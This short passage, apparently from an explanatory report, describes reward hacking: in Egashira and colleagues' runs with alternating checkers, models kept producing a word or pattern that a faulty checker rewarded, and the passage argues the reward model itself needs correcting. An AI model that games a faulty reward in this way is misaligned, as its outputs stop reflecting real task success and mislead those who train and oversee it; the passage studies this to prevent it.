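Correct rewards may not remove a habit the model has already learned. In most of Egashira and colleagues' runs with alternating checkers, the model kept producing the rewarded word or pattern after its accuracy had recovered, because the faulty checker still rewarded it between corrections. The company would have to correct the reward model as well as the agent's individual mistakes, or the next round of training would teach the habit again.
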